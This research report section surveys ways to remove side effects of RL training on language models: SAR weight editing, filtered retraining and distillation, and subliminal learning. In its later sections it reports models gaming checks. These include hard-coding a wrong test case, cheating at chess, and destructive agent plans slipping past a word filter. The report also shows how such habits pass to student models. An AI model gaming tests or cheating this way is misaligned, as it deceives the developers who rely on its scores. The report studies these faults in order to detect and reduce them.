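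Another control kept the strongest components of ΔW but skipped the projection onto the directions of W0. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was similar to SAR's. On AIME 2025, the 32B model scored 75.50% with this control, slightly more than with SAR, and kept 95% of the gain. Most of SAR's success at preserving accuracy therefore comes from keeping the strongest components (line 3 of the algorithm), which Cai, Cao and colleagues had already shown to work with a single component per matrix.

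Zhang and colleagues argue that the projection matters for variety instead. When they drew 256 answers to each AIME 2024 problem, the DeepScaleR model edited with SAR had a higher pass@k than the RL-trained version from two attempts onwards, and the edited 32B model did from four. Over all 256 attempts, the edited DeepScaleR solved 26 of the 30 problems and the RL-trained version solved 25. The control without projection also missed the additional problem. On AIME 2025, the edited 32B model solved 28 problems within 32 attempts, the RL-trained model 27 and the control 26. These differences all favour SAR, but they amount to one or two problems and could easily change if the researchers sampled again. In the table above, SAR recovered none of the variety that DeepScaleR had lost at 32 attempts and random directions recovered all of it, but that loss was also only one problem.

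### Several skills and merged models

Larger differences appeared when training covered several skills. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think was trained on mathematics, programming, instruction following and chat in one run. SAR raised its score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench from 67.61% to 69.09% on version 5 and from 64.30% to 65.25% on version 6, while its instruction-following score fell from 92.42% to 92.05%. Zhang and colleagues infer that the discarded part of the update had made the model worse at programming. By the usual formula, SAR kept 153% of the gain on version 5, but this ratio is unreliable because the original training had raised the score by only 2.8 points from the starting checkpoint's 64.81%.

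They also tested SAR on an unreleased model, where it improved six of seven results on programming tasks for agents and raised the average by about 2.5 percentage points. Other researchers can't repeat this test, and without the starting checkpoint's scores, they can't tell how much of the original gain survived.

SAR can also help to combine two models trained separately from the same starting checkpoint. The simplest method, task arithmetic, adds their weight updates together or averages them, but the updates can interfere with each other. Zhang and colleagues reduced the mathematics model's update with SAR before merging it into the programming model. The scores are averages in percent on AIME and LiveCodeBench:

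| Model | 1.5B, AIME | 1.5B, LiveCodeBench | 14B, AIME | 14B, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model | 40.31 | 27.20 | 74.27 | 56.70 |
| Programming model | 39.48 | 31.80 | 71.04 | 61.00 |
| Task arithmetic | 36.25 | 31.80 | 71.04 | 54.60 |
| TIES | 42.08 | 31.40 | 73.54 | 63.30 |
| DARE with TIES | 40.05 | 31.70 | 73.06 | 64.30 |
| SAR | 43.44 | 32.25 | 74.38 | 63.40 |

TIES and DARE are older merging methods that drop or reconcile conflicting weight changes. SAR did best on three of the four measures, but at 14B it led TIES by less than one point on both tests. The clearest evidence for the projection is that merging the 1.5B models without it lowered the AIME score to 36.25%. That result needs checking because the two mathematics scores published for this control are identical to those of task arithmetic, and its programming score is identical to SAR's. These matches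 may be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Where SAR fails

SAR kept much less of the gain after a long training run. JustRL, another 1.5B model, scored about 52% on AIME 2024 after more than 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and about 43% after SAR. If JustRL started from the same checkpoint as DeepScaleR, at 31.67%, SAR kept roughly 56% of the gain, about as much as random directions did for DeepScaleR.

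Zhang and colleagues explain that short training mostly reorganises what a model already knows, while long training also adds behaviour that the directions of W0 can't express. They found SAR less effective on a programming model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, which had to learn the conventions of running code as well as how to reason about it. SAR recovered the full performance when supervised fine-tuning had taught those conventions first. Training with a separate network that scores individual tokens was another difficult case. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the failures, and it gives no threshold for predicting whether an update is suitable for SAR.

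For someone trying to remove bad habits, the more serious limitation is that Zhang and colleagues measured capability and variety, but not readability, honesty or reward hacking. SAR keeps parts of the update based on their size and fit with W0, neither of which specifically filters out bad habits. In the rank-1 experiments of Cai, Cao and colleagues, the strongest component reproduced a chatty opening along with the correct answer. A reward hack earned reward consistently throughout training, so it may also be among the strong components.

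A developer can measure this by running the habit tests on both the edited model and an interpolated model of equal accuracy. Suppose SAR keeps 87% of the accuracy gain and leaves 60% of the reward hacking. If interpolation with an α of 0.8 does the same, SAR has no added benefit. The published controls don't include plain scaling.

### The discarded part of the update

SAR is promising only if the part of the update it discards is mostly drift. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. Every ten steps during training, they replaced the accumulated update with its strongest component alone. The models earned clearly lower rewards on the training problems than models trained with ordinary GRPO, but did almost as well on the test problems. The rest of the update had mainly improved the fit to the training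 set.

But the same models scored noticeably worse on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. To rule out damage from the repeated edits, Ye and colleagues also took finished models and kept only the strongest component, enlarged to the size of the full update. These are the results in percent for a 7B model, next to the instruction-tuned model that appears to be its starting checkpoint:

| Version | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | SafetyBench |
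|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.66 | 74.64 | 45.01 | 78.34 |
| RL-trained | 78.18 | 74.29 | 52.93 | 77.41 |
| Strongest component only | 74.64 | 71.15 | 49.57 | 73.22 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker components preserve the model's other abilities. But the starting checkpoint had those abilities without any of the components, so the weaker ones must be offsetting damage from the strongest one. Enlarging the strongest component may also cause some of the damage. The edit created a side effect that neither original model had, and a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed it. SAR keeps many more components and barely changed the 32B model's score for following instructions, so it may avoid most of this harm.

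One exception was a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which scored 45.22% on SafetyBench after training and 66.14% with only the strongest component of the weight update. Its knowledge scores rose too. Its training had included two rounds of supervised fine-tuning as well as GRPO, so the edit may have removed damage from the fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues caution that such an edit may not keep the reasoning gains.

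Even the weakest components of a weight update can contribute to the accuracy gain. In *Learning to Foresee* (2026), the weakest 50% of an update's components raised a 1.5B model's accuracy from 23.33% to about 30%, while the strongest 10% raised it to 40.3%.

### The conflict over principal directions

SAR appears to contradict the finding of Zhu, Zhang and colleagues that reinforcement learning avoids the principal directions of W0. If it does avoid them, keeping only the part of the weight update that fits those directions should destroy the accuracy gain.

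Much of the conflict may come from an ambiguity in SAR. Line 1 of the algorithm keeps only the k strongest directions of W0, but the main text defines the space for the projection using all of them. Suppose W0 is a 2×2 matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Projecting ΔW onto the strongest input and output directions keeps only one of its four entries. Projecting it onto all the directions leaves it unchanged, as it does whenever W0 is square and has full rank. If W0 is rectangular, projecting onto all the directions removes only changes that involve inputs W0 maps to zero or outputs it can't produce.

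The published sizes of M suggest that the experiments used far more than the strongest 1% of directions. If U and V each held 1% of the directions, M would contain at most 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, as many numbers as the model has weights. Zhang and colleagues report 0.58% for DeepScaleR and 0.64% for the 32B model. The random control also suggests this, because projecting onto a random 1% of directions on each side would leave about 0.01% of the update's squared length, which could hardly produce 58% of the gain. If this reading is right, the 1% mainly describes how much of ΔW is kept, and SAR's results provide little evidence about the principal directions of W0.

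The studies also measure different things. Zhu and colleagues asked which individual weights training changed, whereas SAR tests which part of a finished update is enough for accuracy. Most of the movement during training could be outside the principal directions even if some of the useful movement is inside them. *Learning to Foresee* uses "principal" to mean the strongest components of ΔW instead, so its results don't bear on the dispute.

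Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, measured the directions themselves. They took the eight strongest input and output directions of each matrix in W0 and calculated how much of each training step's squared length lay outside both sets. The average was 93.8% for Qwen3-8B and 97.7% for GLM4-9B, which they interpret as agreement with the off-principal account. But eight directions are a tiny part of the space. By their own formula, a random update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns would have

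(4,088 / 4,096)² ≈ 99.6%

outside. The remaining 0.4% is much less than the 6.2% they observed for Qwen3-8B. The updates were therefore mostly outside the strongest directions, and yet overlapped with them far more than chance would predict.

Yang and colleagues also edited updates directly, which comes closer to testing whether the overlap is useful. They took a GRPO update to Qwen3-8B, removed the part that overlapped with the eight directions and scaled the rest up to the update's original size. Accuracy on a test of tool use rose, and it fell steadily when they strengthened the overlapping part instead. Adding movement along the principal directions did much more damage than adding the same amount along random ones. However, the unedited update had raised accuracy only from 56.53% to 56.89%, so there was almost no gain for the edit to preserve. The test also had only 68 questions. They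 found the same trend when they repeated the experiment in mathematics and programming, with test sets of 50 and 17 problems.

Experiments that force training into the principal directions have had mixed results. When Yang and colleagues did this with GLM4-9B, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 66.51% at the starting checkpoint to 62.59%. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports that training collapsed with PiSSA, an adapter built from the principal directions. A similar adapter built from the weakest directions also failed, because its updates soon moved into the principal ones. But TinyLoRA's results show that training in the principal directions can improve accuracy, so the collapses may be due more to how each method starts and how large its steps are than to the directions themselves.

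A developer with both checkpoints could settle the question for a particular model by splitting ΔW into the part inside the strongest 1%, 10% or 50% of W0's directions and the part outside. The developer would scale both parts to the same size, add each separately to W0, and measure accuracy and the habit in the two resulting models. If one part produces most of the accuracy gain and the other most of the habit, W0's directions are useful for deciding what to remove. If both parts produce some of each, the developer needs a direction learned from the habit itself, or a method that doesn't require dividing ΔW.

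## Retraining on filtered outputs

Filtered retraining, in which a student model learns from the RL-trained model's good outputs, is meant to keep the accuracy gains without the side effects. In published experiments, students have usually kept about 70% to 90% of the accuracy gain. Researchers know much less about the side effects, because most of these experiments measured only accuracy.

### The procedure

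A developer who has both checkpoints can proceed as follows:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the RL-trained model, including the chain of thought.
2. Keep the correct answers. The check should be stricter than the one used in training, because any reward hack that the model learned will pass the original check.
3. Drop the answers that show the habit. A program can find Chinese characters in English reasoning, but to find overselling someone has to compare the model's report with the log of its work.
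4. Choose the model to train.
5. Fine-tune it to reproduce the remaining outputs, usually for one to three passes through the data.
6. Run the same tests on the starting checkpoint, the RL-trained model and the student, and calculate the share of gain kept and the share of side effect left.

In effect, the student learns from an altered version of the teacher. If π_RL(y) is the teacher's probability of writing output y, and pass(y) is 1 for outputs that survive the filter and 0 for the others, the training data follow the distribution

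q(y) = π_RL(y) × pass(y) / Z

where Z is the share of outputs to that prompt that pass. Suppose 50% of the outputs are correct and clean, 30% are correct but show the habit, and 20% are wrong. Z is then 0.5, and each clean, correct output is twice as common in the training data as in the teacher's own writing. The surviving outputs keep their proportions relative to one another, so the filter has no direct effect on a second habit that the developer didn't look for.

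The habit may also disappear for reasons unrelated to the filter. To check, the developer can train a second student on the same number of correct answers to the same prompts, chosen without regard to the habit. If the habit is just as rare in that student, the filter in step 3 was unnecessary.

### Which model to train

Training the starting checkpoint gives the cleanest test of the hypothesis because that checkpoint never received ΔW, but traits can still pass to it through text that doesn't visibly express them. It also has to learn the whole accuracy gain from examples, which is a disadvantage.

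The RL-trained model already has the accuracy gain, and fine-tuning it on its own outputs should change few of its weights, as in the similar experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues. But this is also a weakness, because ΔW stays in place. Fine-tuning never penalises bad outputs directly. It makes them rarer only by raising the probability of good outputs, since probabilities must sum to one, and mainly on prompts like those in the training data. A model retrained on filtered mathematics outputs might therefore still produce bad outputs in programming.

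A developer can also use the filtered outputs to train a different model, such as a smaller one or one from another family. DeepSeek-AI did this with six Qwen and Llama models. Such a model also lacks ΔW, but the share of gain kept is no longer a meaningful measure, because the student and the RL-trained model started from different weights. It is fairer to compare the student with the same starting model trained by reinforcement learning instead.

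The teacher's writing style may also suit the student poorly. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the outputs of several teachers. Its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 70.0% to 80.4% when the teacher was an RL-trained version of the same model, but fell to 54.4% when the teacher was Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model. The tests cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, so the student may have picked up long-winded reasoning and run out of space.

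### How DeepSeek retrained its base model

The best-known example of filtered retraining is the pipeline in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek-AI wanted the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1-Zero without its mixed languages and poor readability, so it retrained the original base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, twice.

DeepSeek-AI built a small dataset for the first retraining. It collected thousands of prompts and sampled several answers to each from R1-Zero at a temperature of 1.0. It kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format, using rules to detect repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators then rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model used their versions as examples to rewrite more. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose chat model, also translated reasoning into the language of the question. People checked the results again before training.

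DeepSeek-AI then trained the retrained model, Dev1, with reinforcement learning, adding a reward for keeping to one language. This produced Dev2, the teacher for the second retraining. DeepSeek-AI again sampled several answers per prompt and kept only the correct ones. Where a rule couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek-AI described the output as sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read", so it removed reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

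About 600,000 reasoning examples remained. DeepSeek-AI added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, many of them from DeepSeek-V3's training data. The full set held 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek-AI started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on this set for two or three passes, which produced Dev3.

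A second stage of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into the released DeepSeek-R1. It lasted 1,700 steps and rewarded correct answers and consistent language. Only the last 400 steps added rewards from models of human preference, to limit reward hacking. The scores at each stage, in percent, were:

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Following instructions (IFEval) |
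|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 95.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | First retraining | 59.0 | 94.2 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 95.9 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | Second retraining | 78.1 | 95.4 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero had started at 15.6% on AIME 2024, so Dev1 kept 70% of R1-Zero's gain. DeepSeek-AI attributes the loss to the small size of the first dataset, though the rewriting may also have contributed. Dev3 scored higher than its teacher, Dev2, and its gain over the same starting score was 107% of Dev2's. With enough examples, a base model can apparently relearn the accuracy of an RL-trained model from filtered text alone. However, Dev3 scored lower than Dev2 on C-Eval, a test of knowledge in Chinese, at 86.4% compared with 91.9%.

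Creating the two fine-tuning datasets took 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero. For a developer who already has the RL-trained model, sampling from it takes relatively little compute.

The pipeline is not a clean test of whether filtering removes side effects. Dev2 had already been trained with a reward for consistent language, which left less language mixing to filter out. Dev3 was also trained on 200,000 examples that Dev2 didn't generate. DeepSeek-AI reports that mixing was also frequent during the further reinforcement learning that followed, especially when the prompts covered several languages. The scores published for each stage are all benchmark results, so they don't include the rate of mixing before and after each retraining.

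DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that the finished model, R1, may still mix languages when a question is in neither Chinese nor English. Readers outside the company have also reported illegible reasoning in R1, but in the best-documented case, Jose's experiments, faulty servers caused much of it.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the small models, gives more direct evidence because it learned from the 800,000 examples and had no reinforcement learning afterwards. It already mixed languages in a quarter of its answers when Li and colleagues began their training run, even though DeepSeek-AI had removed mixed-language reasoning from the data. The filter may have missed some cases. A small model taught with separate Chinese and English examples may also begin to mix them on its own. Calculating what share of the side effect remains would require the rates of language mixing in its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B,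 and in the teacher.

### How much accuracy the student keeps

Javaheri and colleagues made a more controlled comparison of reinforcement learning with training on a teacher's outputs, which is known as distillation. They were studying how companies might copy a competitor's model, so they measured accuracy and not habits. Each student saw the same questions as the RL-trained version of the same model and learned from one teacher answer per question. The teachers were larger RL-trained models. In a further test, the teacher had eight attempts at each question, and the student learned from one correct answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three mathematics benchmarks, with the shares of the gain calculated from it:

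| Model | Start | After RL | Student, unfiltered | Gain kept | Student, correct answers only | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 72% | 36.6 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 88% | 42.9 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 83% | 80.7 | 88% |

Keeping only correct answers added less than one point for the smallest and largest models. Allowing 32 or 64 attempts per question gave slightly worse results than allowing eight. Perhaps the extra attempts mostly added questions that the teacher answered correctly by luck.

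The filtered 1.5B student's result seems more likely to come from a failed run or a reporting error than from a real effect. Removing wrong answers is unlikely to lower a student's score by 18 points, and Javaheri and colleagues describe the filter's effect as marginal. The table with the filtered results also lists the RL-trained 1.5B model at 62.0% instead of 64.6%.

These teachers were larger than their students, whereas a developer repairing a model would normally use the RL-trained version of the same model as the teacher. Two of the experiments did this, without filtering the answers. Qwen2.5-7B kept 85% of the gain. Qwen2.5-0.5B, tested only on GSM8K, scored 35.6% initially, 48.5% after reinforcement learning and 47.5% as a student, so it kept 92% of the gain. But this student trained on harder questions than the RL-trained model had. With the usual larger teacher, a student scored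 45.1% without the harder questions and 47.4% with them, so the questions probably explain most of the improvement from 45.1% to 47.5%.

*Distillation Defenses* also contains an example of a bad habit that retraining removed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answers a problem by writing a Python program and then making up the program's output. The starting checkpoint got most of its correct answers this way, so reinforcement learning reinforced the habit. A student trained on outputs without any code lost it, and was more accurate as well:

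| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 65.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 79.3% |
| Student of Qwen2.5-14B-RL | 84.7% |

The accuracy evidently didn't depend on the habit of making up program output. But the clean outputs came from a larger model that didn't have the habit. If the developer had instead sampled from the RL-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and dropped every answer with made-up output, few correct answers might have remained. Filtering out such a common habit requires a different teacher model or a great many samples.

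Javaheri and colleagues also offer a theory of why students tend to fall slightly short. On average, fine-tuning on a teacher's sampled outputs reduces

KL(teacher‖student)

which becomes very large if the student gives a low probability to something the teacher often writes. The student therefore has to cover all of the teacher's methods, including those it can't carry out reliably. Reinforcement learning can settle on whichever method works for the model.

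The same theory predicts that students should do better than RL-trained models when given many attempts. This was true of the three models for which Javaheri and colleagues plotted pass@k, where distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did at high k. Retraining might therefore also restore lost variety. The evidence is weaker for a developer who uses the RL-trained model as its own teacher, because a larger teacher can supply solutions that neither the original small model nor its RL-trained version would find.

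Reinforcement learning after distillation made up the missing accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 41.6% this way, against 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone, and the 1.5B and 3B models each improved on reinforcement learning alone by half a point. This step could bring the habit back, since it exposes the student to the kind of training that produced it.

Results from another field are similar but more variable. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) trained four models to match descriptions of security threats with standard codes, a task that a program can check. One baseline fine-tuned each model on a fixed set of answers that had passed the checker. Over 12 benchmarks, the models' average score rose from 36.7 to 45.0 with this baseline and to 48.2 with GRPO, so fine-tuning achieved 72% of GRPO's gain. The share ranged from 56% for Qwen3-8B to 121% for Llama-3.2-3B. The experiment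 compared training methods rather than trying to copy a particular RL-trained model, so it is only indirect evidence about repairs.

### How strict the filter should be

A strict filter removes more of the habit but also removes useful examples. *Beyond Imitation* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the answers itself and learns to bring its probability for each token closer to the teacher's. The teacher's guidance can mislead the student when the student takes a good step that the teacher would not have taken.

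To find such cases, they divided the student's reasoning into segments and had the student finish the problem eight times from each break. A segment made progress if the success rate rose from its beginning to its end. They then looked for segments that made more progress than others but also departed further from the teacher, and masked the most conflicting ones, which means that the student learned nothing from the teacher there. With a 1.5B student and JustRL as the teacher, accuracy in percent was:

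| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 22.50 | 23.33 |
| No masking | 28.33 | 22.50 |
| Up to 30% of segments masked | 32.50 | 25.83 |
| Up to 50% masked | 19.17 | 12.15 |
| Up to 30% masked, with a noisier measure of progress | 17.50 | 11.67 |
| Teacher | 41.67 | 30.83 |

Masking up to 10% was also worse than 30% on both tests. At 50%, the student ended up less accurate than before training. The noisier version, which did not merge neighbouring segments before comparing them, did much worse than no filter, even though it masked no more than the best version. A filter that often rejects the wrong material can therefore do more damage than the flaws it is meant to remove.

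These numbers come from small tests with four answers to each of 30 problems, so the drop from 32.50 to 19.17 amounts to 16 answers. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, which is larger, stayed fairly stable at all three strengths. The method also masks parts of an answer, whereas filtered retraining discards whole answers, so a developer should not copy the 30% setting, but should train students with loose, medium and strict filters and compare both shares for each.

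Alam and colleagues filtered for the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer. Candidates had to pass the checker, avoid degenerate text and give reasons grounded in the question. A small text classifier then scored each candidate from 0 to 1. They discarded those below 0.5 and kept only the best remaining candidate for each prompt, so that prompts with many good answers would not dominate the training. Their full method scored 4.3 points higher than GRPO on average, but this result doesn't show how much the quality filter contributed.

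### The cost on hard problems

Filtering removes the most prompts where the teacher rarely succeeds. If each sample has a probability p of being correct and also passing the habit filter, the chance that n samples leave no usable example is

(1 − p)^n

If the teacher solves a problem once in 16 attempts on average and the developer draws 16 samples, the chance of getting no training example without a habit filter is (15/16)^16, or 36%. If 70% of the correct answers pass a habit filter, the chance that a sample is usable falls from 0.0625 to 0.04375, and the chance of getting no example rises to 49%. Out of 1,000 such problems, about 133 more would have no training example than without the filter.

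The same filter rarely leaves an easy problem without any examples. If the teacher solves a problem half the time, filtering raises the chance of having no example from about 0.002% to 0.1%. The training data therefore shift towards easy problems, and the student may lose part of the gain on hard ones.

The loss is greater if the habit is more common in difficult reasoning, which is plausible for foreign words and gibberish that appear when a model gets stuck. If only 30% of the correct answers to the hard problem are clean, the chance of having no clean example is 74%.

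Drawing more samples can make up for this. At a pass rate of 70%, 23 samples bring the chance that a prompt has no example back to about 36%, and 67 samples reduce it to 5%. The developer can save compute by drawing more samples only for prompts that have no example yet.

Alternatively, the developer can repair the rejected answers. By translating and rewriting answers, DeepSeek-AI kept examples that a plain filter would have discarded, although a rewritten chain of thought may omit some of what led the model to the answer. When none of eight rollouts for a prompt was fully correct, Alam and colleagues showed the model the right answer and asked it to explain why it was right. They filtered the explanations, then trained the model to produce them from the original prompt alone. An explanation written this way may justify the answer without showing how to find it, so they also rejected any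 that revealed that the model had seen the answer.

Average accuracy can hide losses on hard problems. If hard problems make up 5% of a test and the student's accuracy on them falls from 40% to 20%, the overall score drops by only one percentage point. The developer should report separate results for problems that the starting checkpoint rarely solves.

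## What passes through the filter

A student model can pick up a fault from a filtered data set that contains no visible example of it. Sometimes the filter misses examples, or the answers are clean but the reasoning before them leans towards the fault. A teacher model can also pass on a trait through data that doesn't visibly express it, which researchers call subliminal learning. Developers need to know which of these is happening, because a better detector solves missed examples, helps somewhat with reasoning, and may do nothing about subliminal learning.

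### Faults the filter misses

Suppose 20% of a teacher's correct outputs show a bad habit and the detector catches 90% of those. For every 80 clean outputs, two with the habit get through, so the habit appears in about 2.4% of the training data. In a set of 600,000 reasoning examples, the size DeepSeek-AI used, about 15,000 would show the habit. If the student copies the habit at the rate found in its data, and the starting checkpoint never showed it, about 12% of the side effect remains.

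A detector tends to catch the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones. The student therefore learns a subtler form of the habit from the missed examples, and the same detector will underestimate how much of the habit remains.

Filtering for correct answers can make a fault more common. If a teacher hacks the tests in 10% of its attempts and every hack passes, but only half of its honest attempts do, hacks make up 10 of every 55 passing outputs, or 18%. The filter therefore has to be stricter than the check used in training.

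Some misses come from errors in the filter itself. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) searched an agent's plans for 25 patterns of destructive words, including "purge". An error in how the filter recognised word boundaries let through one plan that called a tool named purge_records.

### Clean answers with suspect reasoning

An experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini shows how reasoning can carry a fault even when none of the answers do. Each task was a programming problem with its test cases in the prompt, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by special-casing the wrong one, which counted as a hack.

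The experimenters gave the model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the task, that told it to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. It hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, kept those without hacks, and removed any remaining hacks using a language-model judge and their own reading. This left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, once with the hack-encouraging prompt still attached and once without it.

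Training on clean answers made the model hack less when the hack-encouraging prompt was attached. Without the prompt, it hacked significantly more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. The experimenters report that it hacked almost as much as it did after ordinary training on only hacks. One critic objected to that comparison because the ordinary training had kept the prompt and may mainly have taught the model to follow it.

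Readers also disputed how clean the data were. In a later count, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as wrong. Of ten traces drawn at random, the experimenters judged two clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. If the suspicious traces caused most of the effect, the result is less mysterious, because the model would have learned from them to think about passing tests without being told to, and that thinking would have led to hacks on other problems.

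The same data also affected other OpenAI models. GPT-4o hacked more after training without the prompt. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less, but still more than after training with the prompt. The experimenters concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal, since subliminal transfer should mostly fail between different models. That conclusion assumes that the models don't share a starting point, which outsiders can't check. Training on the code without the reasoning would have separated the explanations better, but the experimenters did not try this.

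They did not think this mechanism explains why today's leading models hack, and they had tested it only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, but it is still relevant to filtered retraining. The effect seems to depend on the gap between the reasoning in the data and what the student would have written for the same prompt. If the RL-trained model is retrained on its own clean outputs, there is almost no gap, and the hacking should fall. The starting checkpoint, however, may never have reasoned about test cases in this way, and could learn to do so from the RL-trained model's reasoning.

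A developer can apply the habit filter to the reasoning as well as the answer, for example by dropping traces that discuss how the answer will be graded. Dropping all reasoning would be even safer, but the student would probably miss much of the accuracy it is supposed to learn.

### Traits in unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises their best-known experiment. A teacher model with a system prompt telling it to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference passed between copies of the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues got similar results with code instead of numbers, and with misaligned behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

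Later experiments tested behaviour closer to what worries developers. Dubiński and colleagues built a teacher that cheats at chess, in a test where the opponent is too strong to beat honestly. They added a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal signals. They had optimised this vector for winning and for the severity of the cheating. The steered model tried to hack in nearly every game. Students trained on 100,000 number sequences it wrote attempted hacks in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of harmless teachers.

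However, those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain much more information than the text. Filtered retraining normally uses only the text. In another of the experiments, a teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student that saw the teacher's probabilities learned part of the function, but one that saw only the text learned only the format of the answers.

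Training on text alone improved a skill the student already had. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to spelling. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while the teacher scored 97.6%. By this report's formula, the student kept 24% of the teacher's gain. A control student trained on the unmodified model's answers scored 26.6%. The result suggests that subliminal learning can transmit useful abilities as well as faults, so a method that blocked it completely might also lower the student's accuracy.

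### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about subliminal learning in a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. In outline, the proof has four steps. Let W0 be the shared starting weights, W0 + ΔW the teacher's updated weights, and J the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs on the training prompts.

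1. The teacher's outputs differ from those of the starting model by about JΔW.
2. The student begins at W0, so JΔW is also the error that its training tries to remove.
3. If training minimises the squared error, one step of size η moves the student's weights by d = ηJᵀJΔW.
4. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is ΔW·d = η‖JΔW‖², which can't be negative.

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction whenever the two models respond differently to any of the prompts, even if the prompts are unrelated to the trait. If the teacher acquired its trait by taking one small step to reduce some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss.

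Filtered retraining of the starting checkpoint meets the condition exactly, because the teacher is W0 + ΔW and the student starts at W0. But the theorem's guarantee covers only the objective that the teacher's training step improved, which for an RL-trained teacher would be the reward. A side effect that came along with the reward might or might not transfer. Suppose ΔW is (1, 1) and the teacher's outputs on the training prompts depend only on the first weight, so that with η = 1 the student moves by (1, 0). A trait measured by the sum of the two weights then rises by 2 in the teacher and 1 in the student, but one measured by twice the second weight minus the first rises by 1 in the teacher and falls by 1 in the student.

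The proof also covers only one step from W0. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result, which doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher once the teacher has moved far from W0. Many RL-trained models have a relatively small KL divergence, which probably keeps them closer to the conditions of the proof than a heavily fine-tuned model would be.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many steps, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher and student started from the same weights. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, but it still recognised digits with an average accuracy of 55.3%, compared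 with about 10% for guessing.

The training steps overlapped with the direction that improves digit recognition 78% of the time, although the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. So in this case, a small bias repeated over many steps accounted for nearly all the transfer.

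This would be an ideal repair if developers could use it on language models, since it blocks the trait without slowing the rest of the learning. But it requires a gradient for the trait, and so a way to measure it. A milder method, which held the student close to its starting outputs early in training and then relaxed the constraint, reduced accuracy only to 49.0%. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing ways of preventing subliminal learning require knowing which trait is being transferred. They therefore can't protect against a habit that the developer hasn't already found.

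### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is an artefact of fine-tuning with LoRA adapters and depends on their rank. They prompted teacher models to love particular animals and trained students with adapters of different ranks. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about preferences. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4% with rank-32 adapters but only 10.3% with rank-512 adapters. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

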